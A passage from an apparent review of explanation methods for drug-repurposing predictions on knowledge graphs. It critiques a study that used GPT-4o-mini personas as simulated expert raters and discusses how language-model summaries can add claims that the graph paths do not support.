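| Validity | 3.50 | 4.06 | 3.81 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.55 | 3.88 |

Participants clearly preferred the adapted explanations, but it is less clear that they did so because the explanations suited the individual reader. The study compared each adapted explanation with REx, not with the explanation for the other persona. If Leo's group had liked Elena's explanations just as much, the improvement would come from better explanations in general. Many participants complained that REx was too complex, which any shorter explanation would have fixed. Showing the same 22 people all three versions would answer this question.

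Participants who shared a persona also didn't agree much on which explanations were good. On a measure where 0.5 counts as moderate agreement, Leo's group scored 0.03 for completeness and below zero for relevance and validity, while Elena's group reached about 0.5 for relevance and validity. For one drug–disease pair, the completeness score fell from 4.09 for the REx explanation to 3.20 for Elena's version and 3.00 for Leo's, so some readers wanted what the adapted versions had left out.

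None of the participants had to decide whether a prediction was right, so the results measure satisfaction. Of the studies described here, only DrugExplorer's measured whether explanations led to better decisions, with a gain of 12 judgements out of 48.

### What a simulated expert leaves out

The reason for using personas is to save time. Nunes and colleagues estimate that training would require about 5,000 ratings. At three minutes each, human experts would need 250 hours, while the language model needs 1.34 hours. Experts are unlikely to have 250 hours to spare, so the realistic alternative to a persona is a fixed formula such as REx's, and a persona may well improve on that.

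The paper's evidence that personas can replace experts is weaker than it looks. The personas' ratings correlated with aggregated expert ratings at between 0.56 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the personas were made from the experts' comments on the same explanations that the experts rated. Leo, who represents only two responses, did at least as well as Elena on most measures. This is odd if the aggregated ratings include all the experts, because a persona with a minority view should disagree with the average. A simpler reading is that GPT-4o-mini can tell a decent explanation from a poor one, whichever persona it plays.

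A persona also can't object for a reason that isn't in its profile or the language model's training data. An experienced pharmacologist who reads the path from repaglinide through CYP2C8 to ibuprofen will recognise CYP2C8 as a liver enzyme and dismiss the path. Elena's profile includes warnings against side effects and vague relations but nothing about enzymes that break down drugs. The language model may have learned what CYP2C8 does, but the researchers would have to test whether it applies that knowledge while rating thousands of paths.

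Training makes such gaps worse, because REx will learn to produce more of any kind of path that the persona overrates. Human ratings of the finished model can reveal this. The 22 participants provided some, but most were early in their careers, and they judged only ten drug–disease pairs. A few senior pharmacologists could review paths that the persona rates highly and look for ones they would reject. At three minutes per path, one of them could review 40 paths in two hours.

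### Sentences that go further than the path

Eleven of the 13 knowledge engineers preferred explanations in ordinary language, alone or with a picture or a rule. Language models can easily write these, but they may add claims that go beyond the facts they are given. For example, given the path "drug X binds protein P, protein P is associated with disease Y", a language model might write, "Drug X blocks protein P and so reduces the inflammation that drives disease Y." The graph doesn't record that X blocks P, that inflammation is involved, or that P contributes to the disease. These claims might be true, and the language model might have learned them from the literature, but the predictor didn't use them.

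The persona study gave its participants such texts alongside the graphs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts for both versions, but it received the persona's profile only for the adapted explanations. The participants may therefore have preferred the writing rather than the paths. The request in Elena's profile for details such as the strength of a drug's binding could even lead the model to add information that the graph lacks. The paper doesn't report a comparison of the texts with the paths. A study could separate the two effects by showing the same path with both styles of text, and different paths with the same style.

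Alnouri and colleagues describe HypoChainer, another tool for drug repurposing, which lets experts ask a language model why a graph neural network made a prediction. The language model answers using connections it retrieves from the knowledge graph. The expert and the language model then build a chain of reasoning together, and the tool filters the predictions by how well the graph supports them.

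Retrieving facts from the graph should keep the language model from inventing some of them. But its answer describes the graph's contents, although the question was about the network's reasons. The network may have ranked the drug first because of albumin, while the language model cites a much better path through a receptor. That answer may help an expert plan an experiment, but it misleads one who is deciding how far to trust the ranking, and better writing makes it more misleading. The filter also favours predictions for which the graph already contains a good argument, and a truly new use of a drug may not have one yet.

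One of the molIEreVIS participants also asked for written summaries of the evidence. Alnouri and colleagues are interested in this idea, but they warn that language models can generate made-up information and want experts to treat the summaries only as guidance. A safer option for paths is a template that turns each link into one fixed sentence, such as "Drug X binds protein P", followed by its source. These sentences would be dull to read, but they couldn't include a claim that the drug blocks the protein unless the graph contained it.
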